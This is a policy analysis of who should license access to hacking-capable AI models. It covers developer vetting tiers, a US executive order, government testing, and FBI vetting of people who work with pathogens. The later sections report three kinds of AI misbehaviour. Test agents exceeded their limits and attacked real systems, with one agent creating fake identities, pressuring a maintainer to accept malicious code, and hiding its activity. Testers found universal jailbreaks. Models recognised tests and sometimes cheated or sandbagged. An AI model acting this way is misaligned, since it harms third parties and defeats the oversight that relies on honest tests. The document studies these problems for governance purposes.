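# Who should license access to dangerous AI capabilities: what developers know and what governments can do

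## What licensing access to an AI model involves, and who does it

Some AI models can find flaws in software that human reviewers have missed for decades. The same model can help a hospital find and repair weak points in its network or help a criminal use them to break in. The developer, the company that trains the model and runs it for users, can limit access to approved people or organisations. Access licensing means deciding who may use a restricted AI model or capability, on what conditions, and when permission ends. Companies do most of this licensing today, though governments have begun to become involved.

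Developers vet people, though blocking harmful requests would be simpler, because a request often doesn't reveal the user's intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer who wants to patch the code and a thief who has stolen it would type the same words. A filter that checks only the words has to block both users or allow both, so the developer needs to know something about the person asking.

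Refusing everybody access puts defenders who obey the rules at a disadvantage, because attackers can still use freely available models slightly behind the best ones, steal a better one, or build their own. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of AI in cyber defence, calls the result an "offensive overhang". It recommends "differential access": openly promoting low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and denying access to the most dangerous by default, with exceptions for a few defenders. The same problem arises between countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, argues that allied defenders will need the same capabilities that justify restriction.

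### The five parts of access licensing

*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) defined the governance of model access as deciding which groups should have what style of access to which aspects of a model, and under what circumstances. This definition describes a single allocation, but in practice a licensor also has work to do before and after it. The whole job has five parts: deciding which models to restrict, admitting users, watching their use, withdrawing access, and reviewing decisions. All five appear in the rules that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, updated in October 2026 for its *Cyber Verification Program*, a vetted-access programme for security professionals.

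Deciding what to restrict requires measuring what the model can do and setting a threshold above which the result counts as too dangerous. The restriction can cover a whole model or one capability within it. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. In June it released a related model, Fable 5, to everyone, but sent some high-risk questions about hacking and biology to an older model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Every tier of Anthropic's verification programme includes the same models, but the tiers have different safeguards, meaning the filters, refusals and account checks meant to stop misuse.

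Admission is the part that most resembles an ordinary licence. Anthropic has three tiers of access. An individual who wants Defense Access, for work such as analysing malicious software, shows a government photo ID and describes the work; the company aims to answer in two days. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with the owner's permission. It covers up to 75 people and requires evidence such as a testing accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people in an organisation, covers the highest-stakes work, such as tests on power grids and the systems banks use to pay each other. Anthropic reviews every application for that tier together with the US government.

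Anthropic monitors use by keeping records of what people ask the model and how it responds. Enrolled users must accept this, although some organisations have exemptions. The company alone decides whether to restrict or end access, which it may do "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application and names no outside body to which the applicant could appeal.

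Different organisations can handle different parts of licensing. A state could decide which capabilities need a licence and let the developer decide who gets access, or it could leave every initial decision to the developer and hear appeals. The parts also require different knowledge. Measuring a model's hacking skill takes engineers and computing power, while checking that a penetration-testing firm is genuine takes a registry and some phone calls.

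### Hosted and downloadable models

A developer can license access to a model only if it still controls the model. A hosted model runs on computers belonging to the developer or a partner cloud company, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can refuse a request, close an account or switch the model off. It has slightly less control when customers use the model through a third-party platform. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may then know less about the user and the purpose of a request.

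The developer of a downloadable model, often called open-weight, publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Anyone can then copy them and run the model privately. Kembery and colleagues pointed out that nobody can retract such a release, and that because the model is open, decision-makers know less about who uses it and for what. Only the first of the five parts of licensing remains, and the developer can perform it only once, before publication. A government could forbid publication in advance, but it also could not recall the copies.

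Licensing is useful only for a limited time. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, in June 2026, that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence and security institute RUSI, judged that open models had made up much of the gap in hacking skill, though closed models kept an advantage in the hardest kinds of exploitation. On either account, licensing gives defenders a head start of some months but does not keep the capability from attackers permanently.

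### Two company programmes

Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April and said that it did not plan to make its model Mythos Preview generally available. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. It chose them for the damage that an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic held back a general release because it did not have strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that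 did. Axios reported that organisations had meanwhile spent two months lobbying the company for a place. In October Anthropic began moving the members into its Specialized Access tier.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opened Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 as a pilot that tied access to a user's identity and to signs of trustworthiness. In April it set out to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work. OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and doubted that it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". However, it also weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which is hard to call objective. The programme now governs a product line called Daybreak, which has a Blue tier that individuals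 can join and a Red tier for organisations. The specialised model GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect the vetting to stop everyone with bad intentions.

The two companies began with different ideas of fair access. One favoured organisations whose software mattered most, while the other favoured users who could prove a legitimate purpose. By the autumn both offered tiered access. The lowest tiers were easy to enter, but the companies relied heavily on their own judgement in deciding who could enter the highest.

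### Public bodies and Executive Order 14409

Four public bodies matter most on the government side:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that NIST, its parent agency, now lists as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, tests commercial models under voluntary agreements with developers.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models and their safeguards, and has worked with CAISI and the company on the filters that Anthropic described in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.
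- The US National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, sets the threshold at which a model's hacking ability brings it under the executive order described below.
- The EU AI Office can demand documents from developers and evaluate general-purpose models, using powers that, as RUSI stressed, rest on a published statute.

The American arrangement dates from 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 contains the provisions on access. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to build, with other offices, a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered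 frontier model". The definition considers only cyber capability, so it would exclude a model that gave dangerous help with pathogens but was poor at hacking.

Within the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", organisations that get early access, and can choose those partners jointly with the government. A general release would normally come after the partners get access.

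Section 3(c) then bars reading any of this as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, as an analysis in Just Security explained. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, drew attention to the other half of the section, because a mandatory system would first need a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

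The order covers restriction and admission, two of the five parts of licensing. It has no procedure for monitoring the partners' use or ending their access. It also doesn't help an organisation that the government and a developer leave out, because section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, says that the order creates no right anyone can enforce in court. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Congressional Research Service analysts saw further gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

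Officials met the deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). People who had attended briefings outlined it to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). It applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either, and it excludes open models.

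Whether developers are free to decline is in dispute. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from Center for American Progress, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from Foundation for American Innovation, both conclude that the government now licenses these models in all but name. They refer to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a Commerce Department directive on 12 June, and to OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Two events in one month are a small sample, and OpenAI did agree to the request. But section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under section 3, and the directive rested on export-control powers. The government can therefore still stop a release even if the order creates no licence, and a developer that has just watched a competitor lose its product will take that into account.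 Foundation for American Innovation also complains that nobody, including the administration, seems to know what a company must do to satisfy it.

### The case for each side

The argument from knowledge favours developers. Admitting a user means predicting that this person, with this model and these safeguards, will do more good than harm. The developer has followed the model since training, has seen which bypasses (ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) succeed against it, and holds the usage data. A public body sees only part of this information, later, and often only because the company agreed to share it. Officials who overrule the company will therefore mostly do so with less evidence. If they agree with the company, their review only adds delay, during which a defender goes without the tool or an attacker keeps it. If the aim is to make the fewest wrong decisions,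 the developer should make them.

Accountability, meaning having to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences, favors licensing by governments. A developer has no contract with the patients of a hospital shut down by an attacker it gave access to, or with the customers of a water company it turned away. The developer also earns money from the decision. Selective access lets it sell a powerful model while keeping the worst uses out of public view, and Axios noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI were then considering a stock-market listing. Kembery and colleagues warned that companies may lack the incentives to govern access responsibly when doing so conflicts with their duties to shareholders. A developer's greater knowledge does not remove this conflict of interest and can make it harder for outsiders to detect. RUSI asked who sets the tiers, on what published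 criteria, and with what recourse for people denied access. Legislators can put those questions to a public body, and courts can overturn its decisions.

That argument supports a public body only if the body submits to such checks. An applicant rejected under a classified threshold and an unpublished framework has about as little basis for contesting the decision as one rejected at Anthropic's "sole discretion".

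## What developers and governments each know about a model's dangers

The argument for leaving access decisions to developers depends on their understanding the dangers of their models better than officials do. Developers get most of that understanding from two kinds of evaluation. In a capability evaluation, testers usually switch the safeguards off to find out what the model can do at its best, since an attacker who stole the model or bypassed its safeguards could use that ability. In a safeguard evaluation, they leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. An access decision needs both results, because a model that can take over a company's network may be safe to offer if its safeguards hold, while a weaker model with poor safeguards may not be.

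Evaluators test hacking skill mostly in two ways. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. In a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines, the model has to chain dozens of steps as a real intruder would. Evaluators run each test several times because a model that fails a task once may succeed on the next attempt. They also cap how much computing the model may use, usually by limiting the number of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changed both how capable a model looked and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A model can therefore score low because the tester could not afford more computing.

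### How a developer learns what its model can do

A developer can start testing a model before it is finished. OpenAI runs fixed tests on its models, monitors them during training and while its own staff use them, and has automated auditors look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Before staff could use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does things its developer did not intend.

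A developer can learn of a model's dangers before most outsiders have seen the model. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that preliminary results were too strong to rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability that the company defines itself. In response to those results, it had already begun testing its safeguards and security more rigorously.

Testing safeguards takes a lot of computing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are bypasses that work on many different requests. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. The company then trains the next model against the attacks it has found and repeats them to make sure they still fail. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests built to defeat the safeguards,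 while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. This rate can't be used to estimate misuse by the public, because most people don't write such requests and a determined attacker can try more than once.

Developers also bring in outsiders to test their models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, has separate sections on hacking evaluations by CAISI, UK AISI and the security company Irregular. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks involving real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any tasks in the top category, "Elite". The improvement is large, but the difficulty labels look unreliable, since Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium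 ones.

Developers get more evidence once people use the model for their own purposes. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5. It continued to attack GPT-5.6's safeguards after release, and when someone reports a bypass, it reproduces the attack, fixes the weakness and tests again. A government tester can repeat the company's experiments but doesn't see what the public tries.

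Even a developer doesn't fully test everything it sells. OpenAI generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model using more computing for each answer, and tests Pro separately only where it thinks the difference could matter. Because extra computing can change a score so much, how well OpenAI knows Pro's dangers depends a good deal on that judgement.

### What a state tester gets, and what it adds

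CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers cover testing before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Outsiders can learn little from that count about what the evaluators found, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, as the news site Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

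Governments can have very little time to test a model before its release. Going by the dates in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), UK AISI had access to an unreleased version of the model for testing from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. Four days were enough only because the institute had already spent five months building the test. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design.

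State testers can also compare rival companies' models under the same conditions. A developer can buy access to a competitor's product, but it can't normally see the competitor's unreleased models or switch off their safeguards. UK AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years. In 2026 it estimated that recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. A licensor needs that estimate to judge how long a restriction will be worth keeping, and no single developer is well placed to make it.

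Governments also hold secrets that help determine what counts as dangerous. An intelligence agency may know which methods hostile states already have and which systems they want to break into, so it can recognise an answer that would give them something new. Much of the information needed to grade a model's answers about nuclear weapons is classified, so a company can't write the whole test alone. The CAISI agreements allow for testing in classified settings, with specialists from other agencies taking part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

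*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing much faster than expected on problems that could help break encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The companies knew what their models could do. The NSA was better able to judge what would follow if an adversary had the same results, but it learned of the progress from the companies.

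The quality of the NSA's own tests is hard to establish. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). VandeHei reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He also called the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack-test the best models. Transformer, by contrast, described CAISI as small but with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Both may be right if CAISI has skilled experts but only the NSA has enough of them to do this testing.

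### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

UK AISI has published the most detailed evidence that a state can measure a dangerous capability for itself. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just withheld from the public. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested it on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to full network takeover. AISI estimated that the attack would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

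The range was easier than a real target because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. But the test may have understated the model's ability, because its results were still improving at the maximum budget of 100 million tokens. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems, but the model got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

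A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. Finishing Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, is better evidence of improvement. Officials relying on the April result would have been judging a version that Anthropic had already improved on.

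People with no special access could check some of Anthropic's claims too. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Claims about finding flaws are especially hard for outsiders to check because a company can't responsibly publish the details of flaws that nobody has repaired. For some time, outsiders have to take part of the claim on trust.

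By December UK AISI had a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to find a path the designers did not know about.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
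| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The result for GPT-6.2 Astra is hard to attribute to chance. If the runs were independent, a model that usually succeeded three times in four would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. However, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses in its abstract that the institute had again switched the safeguards off. The network also had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial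 access than the institute had planned.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said that it had expected the range to hold for much longer. The institute measures progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February the institute estimated this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate, and that newer models then beat even the faster projection. Even at the 4.7-month rate, the length would more than double while a test that takes five months was being built, which helps explain the institute's surprise.

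### What government testers found in the safeguards

Developers know their safeguards best, but government testers have found flaws in them. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called its strongest safeguards to date. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI found a general bypass in six hours. AISI was then unable to verify OpenAI's final fix, which illustrates how much state testers depend on developers even after finding a fault.

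OpenAI put 700,000 processor-hours into its next model, GPT-5.6, and outsiders still found vulnerabilities. Transformer reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This reflects well on UK AISI, but it is weaker evidence against CAISI, because companies write the cards and some of CAISI's work is classified. The public has no way to know whether CAISI found serious weaknesses in these models.

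One explanation is that a company's engineers look for problems where they expect them, and a separate team has different expectations. UK AISI also studies attack methods in general, and in February 2026 it described an automated technique that produces universal bypasses against even the best-defended systems. A specialist team like this can be useful without matching a developer's computing budget, but it needs the developer to give it the right version of the model.

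### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, both developers and state testers misjudged the models they were testing. UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had switched off the developers' misuse filters and opened an internet connection so that the agents could download tools. Agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

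In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

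Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, but that rate can't be applied elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and files on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside its limits, though other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. The institute acknowledged that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider. It had no system for watching the tests as they ran. Its general security monitoring caught the problem by detecting traffic on the anonymity network Tor.

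The institute stopped its most dangerous cyber tests and did not resume most of its evaluation work until around 1 October, after making the changes described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For about two months, Britain had no new results from the tests most relevant to a licensing decision.

Developers made similar mistakes despite their longer experience with their own models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* lists OpenAI's published account of how its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

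These failures matter for licensing because nobody involved wanted to attack anyone. Vetting screens for users with bad intentions, and UK AISI would pass any such screening. The institute concluded that harm can come when people with privileged access use capable agents that exceed their instructions. A licensor therefore needs to know who is asking for access, what the model can do, and what it tends to do when a task is difficult.

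### Models that recognise a test

Models are becoming less likely to behave in tests as they would elsewhere. OpenAI says that its newer models can often recognize when they are being tested, a trait called evaluation awareness. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal that a scenario is a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

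An AI agent can learn a surprising amount from its test environment. In April, UK AISI placed the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sealed one and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the research.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. It may also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Conversely, an agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation may do damage it would otherwise avoid. UK AISI could not determine how far Mythos 5 had believed that its targets were fictional. Anthropic found that the models in its own incidents had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

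All this weakens some results more than others. A model can't fake getting through a hardened network, so the Zero Energy solutions remain good evidence of ability, whatever the models believed about their situation. A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. Successes also need checking, because UK AISI found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. When a model reaches the goal by a shortcut the designers overlooked, its score may overstate the skill they meant to measure.

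Tests of behaviour are affected most when models recognise that they are being evaluated. The developer has an advantage here because it can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour during training and in daily use by staff. OpenAI also monitors its models' written reasoning as they work. A state tester who has the model for four days has little evidence besides the test. As models get better at recognising evaluations, officials who rely on evaluations alone will fall further behind developers.

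### Measuring a danger and setting a threshold

Even with perfect tests, someone would have to decide how much danger to accept. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. An evaluator can count how often a model breaks into a network, but must judge whether that network was hardened enough and how many systems count as "many". UK AISI said that its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. A sceptic could object that nobody was defending the network and that GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite tasks.

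Agreement on a model's rating would not settle what to do about the model. In April Anthropic withheld a model that had finished a weakly defended range three times in ten. In November OpenAI launched a model that it had itself rated Critical and that had beaten a much harder range every time. The decisions are consistent if OpenAI's safeguards were good enough and Anthropic's were not, as each company believed of its own. But what counts as good enough is in dispute. Suppose that safeguards stop 915 of every 1,000 malicious requests. Testers can try to establish that number and estimate how much damage the other 85 might do, but they can't derive from these figures how much damage is acceptable in return for helping thousands of defenders repair their systems.

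When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it argued that broad access would make people safer because the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. The claim about safety is a prediction, and OpenAI may well be the best judge of how those abilities compare. But 700,000 hours of testing do not make the company any better qualified to accept the remaining risk on behalf of everyone whose systems might be attacked. The executive order puts the NSA in charge of the American threshold for hacking ability, and the NSA keeps the details classified. When UK AISI published its findings in December, it measured them against a threshold that OpenAI had written.

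## What developers and governments each know about the users

Once someone has judged a model too dangerous for general release, a licensor has to assess the people who apply to use it. The licensor needs to know who the applicants are, what they want the model for, whether they can protect it from theft, and how much their access would benefit the public. Tests of the model help little with these questions, but developers and governments each know part of the answer to all four.

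| What the licensor needs to know | What a developer has | What a government has |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identity documents, account history | Criminal, immigration and intelligence records |
| Purpose | The applicant's description of the work, and later the requests themselves | Suspicions about links to crime, terrorism or foreign states |
| Security | The applicant's own account of its defences, and signs of stolen logins | Findings of the agencies that supervise banks, power companies and other critical services |
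| Public value | The applicant's record of finding flaws and its past use of the models | Knowledge of which services and suppliers the country depends on |

A developer may have months of an existing customer's requests to review, but it has little more than documents from a new applicant. The photo ID that Anthropic asks for can confirm a person's name but doesn't show whether the police arrested them last month. Developers also lack some facts that any border officer would collect. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

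Purpose is harder to establish, because the main evidence is the applicant's own account. A developer can compare the stated purpose with what the user later asks the model to do, but only after granting access. An intelligence agency may already know that a small security consultancy works for a foreign government, but it will have such information about very few applicants, and a developer can't look it up.

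An applicant's security matters because even an honest organisation can have its access stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, reports that some attempts at misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. The developer may see signs of a theft afterwards, but before admitting an applicant it has to rely mostly on what the applicant tells it. If the applicant is a bank, its supervisor may have inspected its defences, but no supervisor inspects a two-person firm of penetration testers.

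### How the United States vets people who handle pathogens

Since 2003, the US government has used the Federal Select Agent Program to vet people who work with the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, and with toxins such as ricin. Honest researchers and attackers can both use these materials, as they can a hacking model. The health and agriculture departments run the programme together and publish figures on its work.

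To start the vetting, a registered laboratory names a person who has a legitimate need for access, and that person sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. An FBI unit then searches the databases listed in the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). These include criminal and court records, immigration files, mental health records from the military and veterans' departments, Canadian police data, and classified FBI files on terrorism and ongoing investigations. The FBI passes its finding to the health or agriculture department, which grants or refuses access.

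The law defines most of the grounds for refusal. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists the people the departments must refuse, including fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, and people convicted of or under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison. The departments may also refuse anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of involvement with terrorism or of acting for a foreign power, a test no developer could apply by itself.

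At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with these materials, and 230 organisations were registered. During the year the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people. Seven of them were in the country illegally, six had a serious conviction, three used drugs unlawfully and one was under indictment. A court or similar body had ruled on the mental health of another. Since the programme began, the FBI has completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, about one for every 177 assessments.

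Hardly any of these refusals depended on secret information. None of the reasons given in 2024 concerned terrorism or foreign agents. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) examined the first 12,982 cases, in which the FBI had restricted 72 people. One was an agent of a foreign power and none had links to terrorism. Catching that one agent may have mattered more than all the other refusals, and the prospect of an FBI search presumably deters some people from applying. But the refusal rate doesn't measure how many dangerous people get through, because the FBI looks for a record and someone planning a first crime doesn't have one.

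State vetting was slow, at least in the programme's early years. The inspectors found that the FBI usually finished within 45 days, but that it could need anything from two weeks to six months to collect the information on a single applicant. Some court records existed only on paper, and some mental institutions were reluctant to share theirs. The launch in 2003 had also gone badly:

- Of the 9,720 applications that arrived before the November deadline, 41% lacked a form, legible fingerprints or other data.
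- Less than two weeks before the deadline, the FBI replaced 18 experienced temporary staff with nine permanent ones, which cut its capacity from about 1,200 checks a month to 500.
- On the day of the deadline 3,855 applications were still pending, and the government had to let applicants with complete papers start work provisionally.

The FBI cleared the backlog by June 2004 and may well be faster today. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final laboratory inspection reports, taking an average of 19 business days for each. Registering a new laboratory can take far longer. Of the 15 applications under review in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, and one that the programme approved dated from 2019.

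Anthropic, by comparison, aims to answer applications for its lowest tier of cyber access within two days. If open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, as UK AISI estimated, a 45-day check would use up about a fifth to more than a third of the defenders' head start.

The state is better at tracking people after they are approved. The FBI is automatically notified when the police arrest someone on its list, and in July 2024 it was monitoring more than 10,700 people this way. Each person keeps the same identification number when moving between laboratories. A laboratory that ends someone's access must immediately tell the government and give the reason, and approvals last at most three years. If the police arrested an approved user of Mythos for fraud, Anthropic would not be automatically notified.

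The FBI's check on people who work with pathogens would not transfer easily to AI models. Applicants have to be in the United States to undergo it, while Project Glasswing also has members abroad. A government knows most about people who live under its jurisdiction. The FBI also leaves it to the laboratory, which knows the research, to decide whether someone needs a pathogen for their work. Even this state programme therefore depends on private knowledge of why people need access.

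### Defenders whom the licensor overlooks

A criminal record check can exclude a bad applicant but can't identify the organisations that most need access. Telephone networks, power systems, industrial controls and financial platforms run on different software and hardware, and four employees of the American telecoms company Comcast argue in a paper for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, that no single company can see the whole range. A developer that decides alone who gets access could therefore leave entire sectors exposed until similar models become widely available.

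The first members of Project Glasswing give this argument some support. The eleven launch partners were mostly technology companies, with one bank and no power, water or telephone company. Anthropic had a reason to favour technology companies, since a repair to Microsoft's or Linux's code protects every sector that uses it. But it doesn't protect the specialised controller in a pumping station, and the agency that oversees water supply is more likely than an AI company to know how many stations use that controller.

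The Comcast authors want public rules on who is eligible, how to apply, what participants must do in return and in what order they get access. They see no need for a new licensing regime and would have existing bodies coordinate the process, such as the councils through which each sector already deals with the government. Comcast would have a good claim to a place under such rules. Anthropic also names Comcast among the companies it consulted on its data safeguards, so Comcast was not a complete outsider. Neither fact makes the claim about sectors wrong, but a smaller company with no seat on a sector council might want different rules.

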